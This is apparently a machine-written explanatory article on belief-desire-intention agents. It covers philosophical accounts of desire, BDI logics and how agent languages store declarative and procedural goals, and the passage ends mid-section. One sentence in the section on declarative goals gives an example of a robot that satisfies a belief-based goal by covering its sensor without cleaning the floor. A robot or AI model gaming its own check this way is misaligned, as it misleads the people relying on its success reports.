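# Desires in belief-desire-intention agents: what they are for, why they conflict, and how an agent chooses among them

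## What are beliefs, desires and intentions?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes how an agent gets from what it thinks and wants to what it does. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something, such as a person, an animal or a program that schedules aircraft. The theory of planning behind the model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and computer scientists have since built logics, programming languages and working control systems on it.

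A belief is something the agent takes to be true, whether or not it is true. A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be the case, whether or not the agent ever acts on it. An intention is a commitment to a course of action or to an end, and it guides what the agent does and limits its later choices. For example, a robot that does odd jobs at a research station might believe that a parcel is in the storeroom, want it to be at the clinic, and intend to carry it there by the covered walkway.

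In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the informative part of a system's state, desires as the motivational part, and intentions as the deliberative part, which records what the system has decided. None of these requires the robot to feel anything. In their account, a program's beliefs may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, so long as the program updates them as it senses its surroundings and consults them when it selects an action.

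### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Suppose the robot believes that the parcel is in the storeroom when it is on the loading dock. The belief is false, so the robot should change it. Now suppose the robot wants the parcel to be at the clinic, and the parcel is still on the dock. The desire is not mistaken, and if anything should change, it is the parcel's location.

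"Satisfy" is a technical word in this literature. A desire is satisfied when the state of the world the robot wanted, meaning a way things could be, comes about. The robot need not be pleased that the parcel has arrived, or even know that it has.

If two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one is false, so an agent that holds both has made an error. This argument does not apply to two desires that cannot both be satisfied, because desires, unlike beliefs, are not claims about how things are. Conflicting desires may still be a fault of some other kind, but showing that requires a different argument.

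Direction of fit also allows for desires that nobody could act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists some candidates: that pi be a rational number, that one had never been born, that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. We can tell well enough what the world would have to be like to match these attitudes, even if no action will bring that about. Some philosophers reply that these are mere wishes and not true desires.

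Direction of fit does not distinguish a desire from an intention. If the robot intends to carry the parcel to the clinic and the parcel stays where it is, the intention has failed, but it was not false, just as an unsatisfied desire is not false. Looking at how far philosophers got with only beliefs and desires helps explain why anyone would want a third attitude.

### From two attitudes to three

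The older account explains an action by a desire and a belief together. Nora puts the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that boiling water is a step towards making it. She needs both, because the belief alone gives her no reason to act and the desire alone gives her no reason to use the kettle in particular. Bratman (1984) calls this the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention* and traces it to Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman.

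The most widely held theory of desire also pairs it with belief. It usually holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A simpler version leaves out belief and defines desire as a disposition to act so as to bring something about. This is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. On the belief-based version, Janet can want a mango without going to buy one, provided that she would do so if nothing stronger stood in the way.

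The repaired version still has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Dennis Stampe, in which a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and her nerves then dispose her to serve that way, though she does not want the double fault. One answer is to define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action that satisfies it. The player's belief is then not a desire, because producing a double fault is not its function. Rival theories do not define desire by action. They identify wanting something with being disposed to take pleasure in it, with its seeming good, with having one's attention drawn to the reasons for it, or with using it as a reward from which to learn. The dispute remains open, but the BDI literature mostly uses the action-based idea, which is the easiest to build into a machine.

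The desire-belief model holds that intending to start the car is just having certain desires and beliefs about starting it. Bratman rejects this reduction because people are "planning creatures". They decide in advance what they will do, and they sometimes choose between options that their desires and beliefs favour equally. If two routes to the clinic are equally quick and safe, the robot's desires and beliefs favour neither. Once it has decided to take the walkway, though, it can arrange for someone to unlock the walkway door. The decision guides its later actions in a way that its earlier desires and beliefs could not.

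Intentions are parts of plans, and plans coordinate an agent's activities over time and with those of others. Plans can do this only if the agent could carry them all out together. Bratman calls this requirement strong consistency, and he does not apply it to ordinary desires. He acknowledges that his argument in the 1984 paper is indirect. He develops a theory in which intention is a distinct state of mind, and treats the theory's plausibility as evidence against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs.

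### How computer scientists took up the model

Bratman himself helped bring the model into artificial intelligence. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) began from two research traditions that had each solved half of a problem. Researchers on automated planning wrote programs that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal, usually assuming that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists took a list of options as given and asked which had the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A real agent has to both find options and weigh them in limited time. The longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that events will make its assumptions false.

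Their design has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and it groups the intentions into plans. The agent must work out how to carry out its existing plans. For example, if it has decided to read a certain book today, it must work out whether to borrow it or buy it. It also finds further options when its surroundings change. A filter then removes most of the options that clash with existing plans, and the agent weighs up only what is left. Whatever it decides on becomes a new intention.

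An agent can keep a desire after abandoning the plan it prompted as unworkable. The desire may then lead the agent to deliberate again when an opportunity arises. A program that stored only its current plans would have no record of the desire once it abandoned the plan.

Cohen and Levesque formalized part of the theory in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They treated belief and goal as basic and defined intention in terms of them. In the strictest case, an agent with an intention keeps a goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. This definition partly revives the older reduction, but adds persistence over time to supply the commitment.

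Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead gave intention equal standing with belief and goal. Their logic represents each attitude by a set of possible worlds. Each world is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent could act differently. An agent that is unsure of the facts considers several of these trees possible, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. Roughly, cutting each of these trees back to the futures the agent has chosen to aim for gives its goals, and cutting them back further to the futures it has committed to following gives its intentions. Since the goal trees are cut from the belief trees, the agent must believe that its goals are at least possible to reach.

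Engineers were building such systems at the same time. *Planning Agents*, a paper on the design of rational agents, names the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987, as the first implemented BDI architecture. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff reported on OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. Operators may ask such a system to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize runway traffic, but it may be unable to do all three.

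The two researchers also gave an engineering reason for the third attitude, intention. A system that recalculates its best action at every step wastes time while conditions such as the wind change, and one that always runs each procedure to the end may continue after the procedure has stopped making sense. To avoid both problems, a system has to store its current decision and reconsider it only when something important has changed. They call this stored decision the system's intentions. The argument is about computing time, so it holds whatever one thinks about the machine's psychology.

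### Desires, goals and intentions

Before an agent commits to anything, it selects which of its desires to pursue. These selected desires are its goals. They must be compatible with one another, even if the agent's desires conflict. Rao and Georgeff make this distinction in their 1991 paper, where goals are chosen desires that are consistent and that the agent believes it can achieve.

An intention differs from a goal in that the agent has committed to it. If the robot wants the floor to be clean and selects that state to pursue, it has a goal. When it commits to sweeping the floor this morning, starting from the far wall, it has an intention. An agent can also intend an end before it has chosen any means. In either case, it plans around the intention, rules out options that conflict with it and does not reconsider it without a reason.

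The meaning of "goal" varies widely in this literature. In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, Leask observes that the word can mean anything from something close to a desire to a course of action that the agent has already chosen. He adds that a goal need not be one of the agent's desires, since a desire may be too general to act on and the goal may be a more concrete substitute for it.

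In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the word "goal" has a more technical sense. An agent's goals are whatever holds in all the futures it has picked from those it thinks possible, so if the sun rises in all of those futures, sunrise is one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff point out that such an agent has as a goal everything it believes, including inevitable facts. They designed their own logic to avoid this result. Their agent can have the goal of getting a tooth filled and believe that pain always comes with it, without having the pain as a goal.

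"Desire" and "intention" also vary in meaning. Rao and Georgeff noted in 1995 that desires, unlike goals, may be incompatible with one another, but then adopted axioms that require an agent's desires to be consistent. The desires in their logic are therefore closer to goals. The lecture slides *Intentionality* describe a scheme from Paglieri and Castelfranchi in which an agent first checks whether a desire is impossible or will come true by itself, then chooses among the remaining desires by cost, urgency and incompatibility. The result of that choice, which must be consistent, is called intention.

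The usage has not settled since. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of recent systems, treats goals and desires as the same thing and calls a desire an intention once the agent has adopted it for active pursuit. In this usage, intentions rather than goals must be consistent. So "an agent's goals must be compatible" is true by definition for Rao and Georgeff (1991) and false for Agiollo and Omicini, although they could agree about how every agent in question behaves. It is safer to check at what stage an author requires consistency than to rely on the word "goal".

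### A robot with six hours

We can use a small example to compare the answers that philosophers, logicians and programmers have given. A robot at a research station can work for 6 more hours before it must recharge. It desires four states of the world.

| | Desired state | Hours needed | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The parcel is at the clinic | 4 | 7 |
| B | The water sample is in the laboratory | 3 | 5 |
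| C | The greenhouse is watered | 3 | 4 |
| D | The floor is clean | 3 | 3 |

The worth figures measure, on a single scale, how strongly the robot wants each state, and the worth of several states is the sum of their individual worths. The robot works on one state at a time, and time spent on one does not advance the others. A partly achieved state is worth nothing. For now, the robot's beliefs about these figures are correct, and it achieves any state it spends the full time on.

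The robot correctly believes that achieving all four states would take 13 hours, but it still wants all of them. At this point they are only desires, because the robot has not selected any of them as a goal or formed an intention. The table also describes the desired states without specifying who should bring them about. If a nurse passing the storeroom happens to take the parcel along, A is satisfied without any work by the robot.

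## Is a desire for a state of the world or for an action?

The robot's table lists states of the world and no actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories take desires to be for conceivable states of affairs, even when people report them by naming a thing or an activity. On this view, every desire could be listed as the robot's are. Someone who wants new skates wants it to be true that she owns new skates, and someone who wants tea wants it to be true that she drinks some.

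The main argument for this view starts from what would satisfy a desire. Suppose Nora wants tea. She could get a cup soon or someday, and she could drink it or leave it undrunk. Only some of these outcomes would give her what she wants, and we can't tell which from the word "tea". If she wants to drink a cup soon, we capture her desire by describing that state, not just by naming tea. The encyclopedia makes the same point about an owl that wants a vole. The owl presumably wants to eat the vole soon, so catching it and never eating it would not satisfy its desire.

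The view also explains how desires connect with beliefs and intentions. The robot wants the floor to be clean and believes that sweeping will make it clean, so it forms an intention to sweep. The desire and the belief are connected because both are about the same state. If the robot simply desired the floor, its belief about sweeping would not connect to that desire. States can also contradict each other, so desires for them can conflict. Wanting a window open conflicts with wanting it shut because the window cannot be both. This conflict would be hard to explain if both desires were just for the window.

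### Three ways to want a clean floor

The robot wants the floor to be clean. It could instead want to cause the floor to be clean, or want to clean the floor itself. If a colleague cleans the floor unprompted, only the first of these desires is satisfied.

| What the robot wants | A colleague cleans the floor unasked | A colleague cleans it because the robot asked | The robot cleans it |
|---|---|---|---|
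| That the floor be clean | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| That it bring it about that the floor is clean | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| To clean the floor | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

A robot that wants to clean the floor has an action-desire, a desire to do something itself. Wanting to bring about a clean floor falls between a desire for an action and a desire for a state of the world. The robot wants a state in which it has caused the floor to be clean, and it can cause this by persuading somebody else to clean it.

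The distinction affects which desires conflict. The robot does not have time both to deliver the parcel and to clean the floor. If it only wants the floor to be clean, a colleague can sweep while the robot delivers the parcel, and both desires are satisfied. If it wants to clean the floor itself, the colleague's help makes things worse, because it leaves the robot no dirty floor to clean.

An agent often has an action-desire because it desires a state. The robot may want to clean only as a means to a clean floor. Its desire is then instrumental and has no point once the colleague has finished. People can also want to do something for its own sake. A member of staff might want to do her share of the chores, and cleaning the floor would be an instance of doing her share, not a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia would call her desire to clean the floor a realizer desire. If the colleague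 cleans the floor first, that desire goes unsatisfied, but she could still satisfy her desire to do her share by doing another chore.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the nature of desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) discuss a principle that further separates the two cases. Philosophers since Plato have commonly held that nobody can desire what they think is already so. If that is right, the robot stops wanting the floor to be clean once it believes that the floor is clean, though it may then want the floor to stay clean. It could still want to do the cleaning itself, since it knows that it has not done any. Lauria and Deonna also list philosophers who reject the principle.

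### Wanting to do something oneself

Defenders of the standard view can say that an action-desire is also for a state of the world, namely one in which the agent performs the action, but this state is hard to specify precisely. Suppose the robot is named Unit 7 but does not know it. If it reads that Unit 7 is an excellent cleaner, it might want Unit 7 to clean the floor without wanting to do any cleaning itself. So the robot's desire to clean is not quite a desire for the state in which Unit 7 cleans the floor.

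Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, proposed an account that handles such cases. He observed that, grammatically, we can expect things as varied as a cat, winter, to shovel snow, or that mankind will someday inhabit at least five planets. The things we want look just as varied, but Lewis argued that they are all properties, or ways an individual might be. To want something is to want to have a property. A robot that wants to clean the floor wants to have the property of cleaning the floor. This property doesn't involve the name "Unit 7", and the robot still lacks it when a colleague cleans the floor.

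Lecture notes by Holton (2005) distinguish two claims in this account, which he explains for belief. The first is that the self belongs to the attitude, so it need not appear in the content. The second is that the content is a property rather than a proposition. For desire, this means that the robot and its colleague want the same thing if each wants to clean the floor, even though the floor needs cleaning only once and one of them will be disappointed. If each only wants the floor to be clean, a clean floor satisfies both. Critics object that the account relies mainly on the idea of ascribing a property to oneself but doesn't explain it.

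Lewis treated desires that are not about oneself as a special case of desires that are, so wanting the floor to be clean becomes wanting to inhabit a world in which the floor is clean. This works badly for worlds that do not contain the agent. A scientist, for example, might want the ice sheet to survive whether or not she had ever existed. Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* explains that if an attitude fits a world only when I have the relevant property in that world, then no attitude of mine can fit a world in which I do not exist. *Selfless Desires* (2007) argues that many of our desires do rank outcomes in which we do not exist, and that we need such desires to explain rational action.

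This objection doesn't affect Lewis's treatment of action-desires, since nobody can clean a floor without existing. One could use his properties for action-desires and ordinary propositions for all other desires. That would give up the uniformity that made the account attractive, but it would fit the fact that somebody else's cleaning the floor can satisfy my desire for a clean floor but not my desire to clean it.

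Other philosophers deny that an action-desire is for any state or proposition. They argue that a thing to be done can be done or left undone but, unlike a proposition, can't be true or false. Hector-Neri Castañeda called the content of an intention a "practition", which joins an agent to an action without being true or false. Michael Thompson has argued that the object of wanting or intending to do something is not a proposition. A similar dispute concerns intentions generally. We usually report them with an infinitive, as in "the robot intends to sweep", which fits the view that they are for actions. But a parent can also intend that a child be home by ten, which looks like an intention for a state.

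*Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu, 2015) responds to an argument by Talbot Brewer that is specifically about desire. Brewer might want to go fishing to catch a tasty trout, to be in beautiful mountains, or to wade in cool streams. Fishing appeals to him differently in each case, and Brewer thinks that "he wants it to be the case that he fishes" doesn't capture the difference. Sinhababu replies that "he wants to fish" doesn't capture it either. With both wordings, we have to mention a further desire, such as the desire to catch a trout, to explain what draws him to fishing.

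Sinhababu's reply seems right, but it shows only that the infinitive has no advantage here, not that the infinitive and the that-clause mean the same. The floor example cannot settle the question either, because everyone agrees that the robot's action-desire is unsatisfied if its colleague does the cleaning. Knowing what would satisfy an agent's desires is enough to predict what it will do. Programmers, however, have to choose whether to store a goal as a description of a state to reach or as a task to carry out.

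### Can we simply want things?

Several philosophers object to the standard view that desires are for states of affairs. In ordinary speech, we mostly say we want things, such as a beer, a motorcycle or a person. Brewer points out that "desire" most commonly takes a direct object, and Paul Thagard concludes that desires are directed towards things, not states of affairs.

Thagard also has a psychological argument, which is stronger than the grammatical one. Most mammals do not recognize themselves in mirrors, and he thinks they cannot represent abstract relations such as causation. So a rat that wants food probably does not represent the state of itself having food. If human hunger works like a rat's, our desire for food is probably no more complicated.

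Sinhababu defends the standard view with an example in which Jenny and Charles both desire the actor Johnny Depp. Jenny wants to make love to him, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If desires were simply for objects, Jenny and Charles would have the same desire, but they don't. We could say that they desire Depp for different reasons, but the difference is that they want different states to come about.

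We need the same information to predict behaviour. Jenny also desires chocolate and a diamond necklace. Given the chance, she will eat the chocolate and wear the necklace, not the other way round. We couldn't predict this from a list of the objects she desires. Sinhababu has no formula for turning "she wants the necklace" into a description of a state, because the right description depends on what we know about her. He thinks the short form works in conversation because the audience can usually fill in the rest.

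Sinhababu extends the argument to animals. His dog Rover desires some meat and another dog, Lassie, and he tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie. In reply to Thagard, Sinhababu says that Rover does not need an abstract concept of eating, because whatever in Rover makes him try to eat the meat is part of what makes his desire a desire to eat it. On this view, an agent needs little to have a desire with a state as its content, which is convenient for anyone who wants to attribute desires to simple machines.

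Someone who thinks that desires are for objects could put the missing information into the attitude. Jenny would then have one attitude, desiring-to-eat, towards chocolate and another, desiring-to-wear, towards the necklace. Sinhababu objects that psychology would need a new kind of attitude for everything one can do with an object. This view would also leave unexplained why these attitudes share features such as motivating action and directing attention.

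In *Limits of Propositionalism*, Alex Grzankowski replied to Sinhababu's criticism and mostly conceded the point about desire. He says desires may always need propositions if their role is to motivate us or to determine when we are satisfied. He adds evidence from language. "Sally will want a car tomorrow" could mean that her desire will begin tomorrow, or that she will want to have the car tomorrow. The easiest explanation of the second meaning is that the sentence contains an unspoken "to have", which "tomorrow" modifies.

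He argues instead that liking, loving, fearing and hating can be directed at things. If Bill fears a man, there must be a particular man he fears. But Jones can fear that a disease will kill him with no particular disease in mind, so "Jones fears a disease" cannot be short for any sentence of the form "Jones fears that...". Desire doesn't show this difference, since "Sally wants a sloop" and "Sally wants it to be the case that she has a sloop" can both be true when there is no particular sloop she wants.

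Michelle Montague holds that desires depend on a more basic attitude of liking, which can be for a thing, such as chocolate, though she does not directly deny that desires are for states. If Grzankowski and Montague are right, a complete psychology will include attitudes to objects alongside desires for states. Grzankowski, for example, wants his brother to be happy because he loves him, and that desire is still for a state of the world.

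### Do we want propositions?

Merricks (2009), in *Propositional Attitudes?*, makes the more radical claim that desire is never a relation between a person and a proposition, even when a that-clause fully expresses what the person wants.

Merricks wants his children to flourish. He takes a proposition to be an abstract object that represents things as being a certain way. The proposition that his children flourish is true because his children flourish, so the proposition and the flourishing cannot be the same thing. He wants the flourishing, and he says it would be pathological to want an abstract object in the same way.

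One solution is to identify a true proposition with the event that makes it true, as Bertrand Russell's 1903 account seems to do. Wanting the proposition would then be wanting the event. But if the children never flourish, there is no such event, and on Russell's account there would be no such proposition either. This is a particular problem for a theory of desire, because people often want things that never happen.

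Merricks rejects three other ways to analyse wanting as a relation to a proposition. On the first, wanting his children to flourish consists in having a desire that is satisfied if and only if the proposition that they flourish is true. Merricks agrees that the two go together, but he thinks he has a desire with that satisfaction condition because he wants his children to flourish, not the other way round. On the second, he wants the proposition to have the property of being true. But we also express this desire with a that-clause, so the analysis applies to it again, which leads to an infinite regress. On the third, he wants things to be as the proposition represents them. This leads to the same regress unless it just means that he wants his children to flourish, which is what we were trying to analyse.

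He thinks propositions are suitable objects of belief because beliefs are true or false, and propositions are the basic bearers of truth and falsity. Desires are satisfied or unsatisfied, not true or false, so he sees no similar reason to make propositions their objects.

Merricks holds the general conclusion provisionally, in case somebody finds a better analysis. That conclusion does little to undermine the idea that desires are for states of the world, and may even support it. He accepts that a that-clause can state exactly what someone wants, and that a matching proposition is true if and only if the desire is satisfied. Logicians can therefore still use propositions to describe desires and work out which ones conflict. Likewise, a program may already have the sentence "the floor is clean" in its memory, but its designers want it to produce a clean floor.

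### Getting what one asked for

A desired state can come about in a way that the person finds useless. For example, Nora wants to drink a cup of tea soon, and somebody brings her a cup that is stale or laced with arsenic. William Lycan and others have used such cases to argue that it is very hard to specify what anyone wants. The examples rely on our sense that Nora has not got what she wanted, but some philosophers think that her desire is satisfied and she is merely disappointed.

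Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, try to settle the matter without relying on this intuition. They argue against the principle that if someone wants p, then she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible worlds where p is true. In their example, Millie is eating a biscuit and wants to drink some milk. The only milk she believes is available is spoiled, and she does not drink it.

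1. If one of Millie's desires is satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk, she is disposed to do what she believes will result in her drinking milk.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, though she believes that this would result in her drinking milk.
4. So Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk.

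Her desire is satisfied only when she drinks milk in certain ways, and Grant and Phillips-Brown call such desires "ways-specific".

An opponent might reject the second premise and say that Millie was speaking loosely, like people who live just outside Paris and tell strangers that they live in Paris. If challenged, those people should take back what they said, because their home can't be both inside and outside the city. But Millie can insist both that she wants to drink milk and that she wants to drink fresh milk. She is like a resident of the Marais who says he lives in Paris, which is true but leaves out the district.

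The third premise faces a better objection. Perhaps Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and her desire not to be sick stops her. Portia, for example, is disposed to buy a Porsche and does not buy one because it would ruin her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that Portia sees something in the purchase, such as driving fast, whereas nothing about the spoiled milk appeals to Millie. (Frank Jackson's distinction between wanting a state and wanting a feature of it bears on whether a conflict like Portia's is irrational.)

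They also offer an example with no competing desire. Trina wants to have a tree planted in her garden today to hide a neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. If somebody offered to plant one for free, she would not mind either way, and this indifference explains why she does nothing.

The first premise assumes that people are disposed to satisfy their desires. One could object that they are instead disposed to do what will make them feel satisfied. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply with the example of someone who works to make her name live on after her death. She knows she will not be there to enjoy it and takes no pleasure in merely trying, yet she is disposed to bring it about. She is therefore motivated to satisfy her desire, not to feel satisfied.

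Trina's case is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on how we weigh disgust at sour milk. We could still describe her desire in two ways. We could say that she wants a tree but only some ways of getting one would satisfy her, or that she really wants a tree tall enough to hide the statue and "she wants a tree" is an incomplete report. Grant and Phillips-Brown accept both reports as true. On either description, a state of the world more specific than the words she used would satisfy her.

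Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, defends the standard view by arguing that there are several concepts of satisfaction and that philosophers' intuitions fail to distinguish them. He focuses mainly on desires that depend on their own persistence. For example, you might want to swim at midnight only on the assumption that you will still want to then. If the desire has gone by midnight and somebody throws you into the lake, you swim at midnight, but it is odd to say you got what you wanted. Shaw argues that such cases are no longer a difficulty for the standard view once we distinguish the concepts.

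The same problem arises for the robot, since "The parcel is at the clinic" would be true even if the parcel arrived crushed. In the six-hour example, we can stipulate that the four descriptions cover only acceptable ways for the states to come about. The designer of a real robot would have to specify the acceptable ways or find some way for the robot to learn them.

### Wants that no action could serve

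If desires are for states of the world, some may be for states that no action could produce. As in the earlier discussion of direction of fit, a person might want never to have been born, want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do, or want pi to be a rational number.

I cannot satisfy any of these desires, but the reasons differ. A world in which I was never born is possible, but it is too late for me to bring it about. The committee has yet to meet, but any action of mine that won a favourable decision, such as lobbying the members, would defeat the desire, because they would not then have decided regardless of what I did. There is no possible world in which pi is rational. If the content of a desire is the set of worlds that would satisfy it, then wanting pi to be rational has the same content as wanting seven to be even, since both sets are empty. The standard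 view therefore needs a finer description of states than possible worlds provide, or it has to deny that anyone can want either.

The examples are a bigger problem for the action-based theory of desire. The theory can explain a farmer's desire for rain because, although he cannot make it rain, he would do a great deal if he believed it would work. It is much harder to say what he would do if he wished he had never been born, or what he would have to believe about the committee.

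One reply is that these attitudes are mere wishes. This saves the theory, but only by excluding the counterexamples by definition, unless wishes and desires differ in some independent way. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to David Wall, is that people with such desires are disposed to act on them, even if reasonable people are unlikely to do so. Galen Strawson challenges the theory further by imagining creatures that cannot act at all but feel pleasure and displeasure at what happens around them. If such a creature is pleased by sunshine and unhappy when it rains, it seems to want sunshine, although it has no disposition to act.

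A person may also have a disposition without a desire. Lauria and Deonna describe Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. He does not enjoy doing so, does not want to listen to anything and sees nothing good in it. Quinn's intuition is that the man does not want to turn on radios. Lauria and Deonna call the view that desire is essentially motivation the main "dogma" about desire, because many debates presuppose it and few philosophers defend it in detail.

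The theory also needs correcting for desires that action can serve, such as Millie's desire to drink milk. She is not disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk. An action-based theorist could respond that her dispositions determine what would satisfy her desire. Since she is disposed to drink fresh milk but not spoiled milk, only fresh milk would satisfy it. This gives the right answer for Millie, but it doesn't help with the person who wishes never to have been born. We know what that person wants, even though she has no disposition from which we could work it out.

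These cases suggest that dispositions to act are good evidence of what somebody wants but do not define wanting. Some theories define desire by a set of typical features, including action, pleasure, attention and judgments of goodness, and count an attitude as a desire if it has enough of them. These theories can include the wish never to have been born, but they are vague about how many features are enough. Designers of BDI agents can mostly avoid the issue. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic keeps a desire from becoming a goal if the agent believes it unachievable, so such a desire might stay in the robot's memory indefinitely without affecting how it spends its six hours.

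## How do agent programs tell a desired state from a task?

A programmer who wants the robot to deal with a dirty floor can give it a task to carry out (a procedural goal) or a description of the state to reach (a declarative goal). *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) mentions the alternative names "goals-to-do" and "goals-to-be".

The procedural version is a list of steps:

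```
when asked to clean the floor:
    fetch the broom
    sweep from the far wall to the door
    report success
```

Most platforms for building BDI agents worked this way in 2002, because a robot can follow a ready-made procedure quickly. That year Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, proposed keeping the procedures and adding a description of what they are for. They write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), meaning "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". For the floor, s is "the floor is clean", P contains a plan for sweeping and another for mopping, and f might be "builders have torn up the floor". The robot then runs this loop:

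```
repeat:
    if the robot believes the floor is clean: stop, report success
    if it believes builders have torn up the floor: stop, report failure
    otherwise run a plan whose conditions hold,
        breaking off as soon as the robot forms either belief
```

This goal is declarative because of s and f, but it still has a procedural part. Winikoff and colleagues wanted both because an agent that stored only descriptions might adopt goals it had no way to achieve.

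### Four situations

The two robots behave differently in each of these cases.

| Situation | Robot with only the task | Robot with the state and the plans |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is already clean | Sweeps anyway | Stops at once and reports success |
| A colleague cleans the floor while the robot is sweeping | Sweeps to the end | Breaks off and reports success |
| The robot finishes sweeping and the floor is still dirty | Reports success | Runs a plan again |
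| Builders have torn up the floor | Sweeps until a step fails, if one does | Gives up and reports failure |

A programmer can fix the first case by checking the floor before the task starts. Braubach and Pokahr report in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* that the Procedural Reasoning System already made this kind of check. But checking at the start does not help if the colleague arrives later. Suppose the robot has six hours and starts sweeping, and a colleague finishes the job an hour later. The declarative robot has five hours left, enough to take the parcel to the clinic. The procedural robot sweeps for another two hours and then has too little time for the parcel.

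Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the other cases with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. While the cat is on the chair, somebody moves the chair out of range of the table. The plan has failed but the cat still wants food, so it makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf. It finds food on the shelf, eats it and never goes on to the table. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have carried out its original plan and reached an empty table. Whether a plan succeeds is therefore separate from whether its goal is achieved, and a program that stores only the plan cannot represent this difference.

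The declarative robot checks whether it believes the floor is clean. If its dirt sensor is broken, it may stop while the floor is dirty, leaving the desire for a clean floor unsatisfied even if the program reports success. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use a logical notation that can distinguish a goal that the floor eventually be clean from a goal that the robot eventually believe it is clean. A robot with only the second goal might achieve it by covering its sensor, without cleaning the floor.

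Retrying can also go wrong, because the loop ends only when the robot believes s or f. If the programmer leaves something out of f, the robot may keep trying forever. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) describes an agent that wants to quench its thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda, but the shop has run out of soda and sells bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, may give up on quenching its thirst, while one built on Winikoff and colleagues' design may wait indefinitely for more soda.

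Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, lets her buy the water. It restarts a goal only if the agent has a plan it can run now. Otherwise the goal is blocked, and the agent can look for another way to achieve the larger goal it served. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that this works only if plans that can run also tend to succeed. For example, a robot whose broom only moves the dust around can always sweep again, so its goal is never blocked.

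### Reaching a state and keeping it

So far the robot has had an achievement goal, which means it has to reach a state. It might instead have a maintenance goal, which means it has to keep a state true. "The floor is clean" could describe either kind of goal. In the six-hour example, the robot only has to reach each of its four states once.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues express the difference in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states over time. Where φ stands for "the floor is clean", an achievement goal is ◇φ, which means that φ holds at some point. A maintenance goal is □φ, which means that φ holds at every point. Once the floor is clean, ◇φ is true whatever happens later, so the robot can delete the goal. But a clean floor today does not make □φ true, because the floor may be dirty tomorrow. A program that deleted a maintenance goal whenever its state held would delete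 it just when things were going well. Braubach and Pokahr make a related point about the rule that an agent should pursue only unachieved goals. For a maintenance goal, they think the rule should mean that the agent does not look for plans while none is needed, though it keeps the goal.

A strict maintenance goal to keep the floor clean fails permanently the first time the floor gets dirty. A weaker version, □(¬φ → ◇φ), requires that whenever the floor is dirty, it is clean again at some later point. This sets no deadline, so a robot that cleaned once a year would satisfy it. A designer who wants the floor clean most of the time has to add a time limit.

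Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, program a museum robot with a maintenance goal that may lapse as long as the robot then acts to restore it. The robot stores the belief that its battery is charged. When the charge falls below 20 per cent, the robot deletes this belief, which creates an achievement goal to recharge. That goal ends when the battery is full, but the rule that created it stays in the program and applies again the next time the battery runs low. They note that this only repairs lapses, and that a realistic agent would also need plans to prevent them.

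Sardina and Padgham describe a cleaning robot that works similarly. A rule tells the robot to consider adopting the goal of a clean room when it is idle and believes the room is dirty. It drops the goal if other work comes up. Each cleaning is an achievement goal that ends once the room is clean, while the rule encodes the robot's lasting preference for a clean room. Sardina and Padgham note that other researchers call such rules desires.

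### How AgentSpeak, Jason and GOAL store goals

In AgentSpeak, the robot's goal would be `!clean(floor)`, which by definition means that the agent wants to reach a state in which the floor is clean. In practice, adopting the goal produces an event, and the interpreter looks for a plan whose label matches the event and whose conditions the agent believes hold. It puts that plan on a stack and works through the steps. The interpreter does not check whether the agent has come to believe `clean(floor)`. Unless the programmer adds that check, renaming the goal to `!job(7)` throughout the program would not change the robot's behavior.

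Jason is an extended version of AgentSpeak that runs on Java. Hübner and colleagues showed in 2006 that a Jason programmer can get declarative behaviour from these task-like goals by adding a few standard plans:

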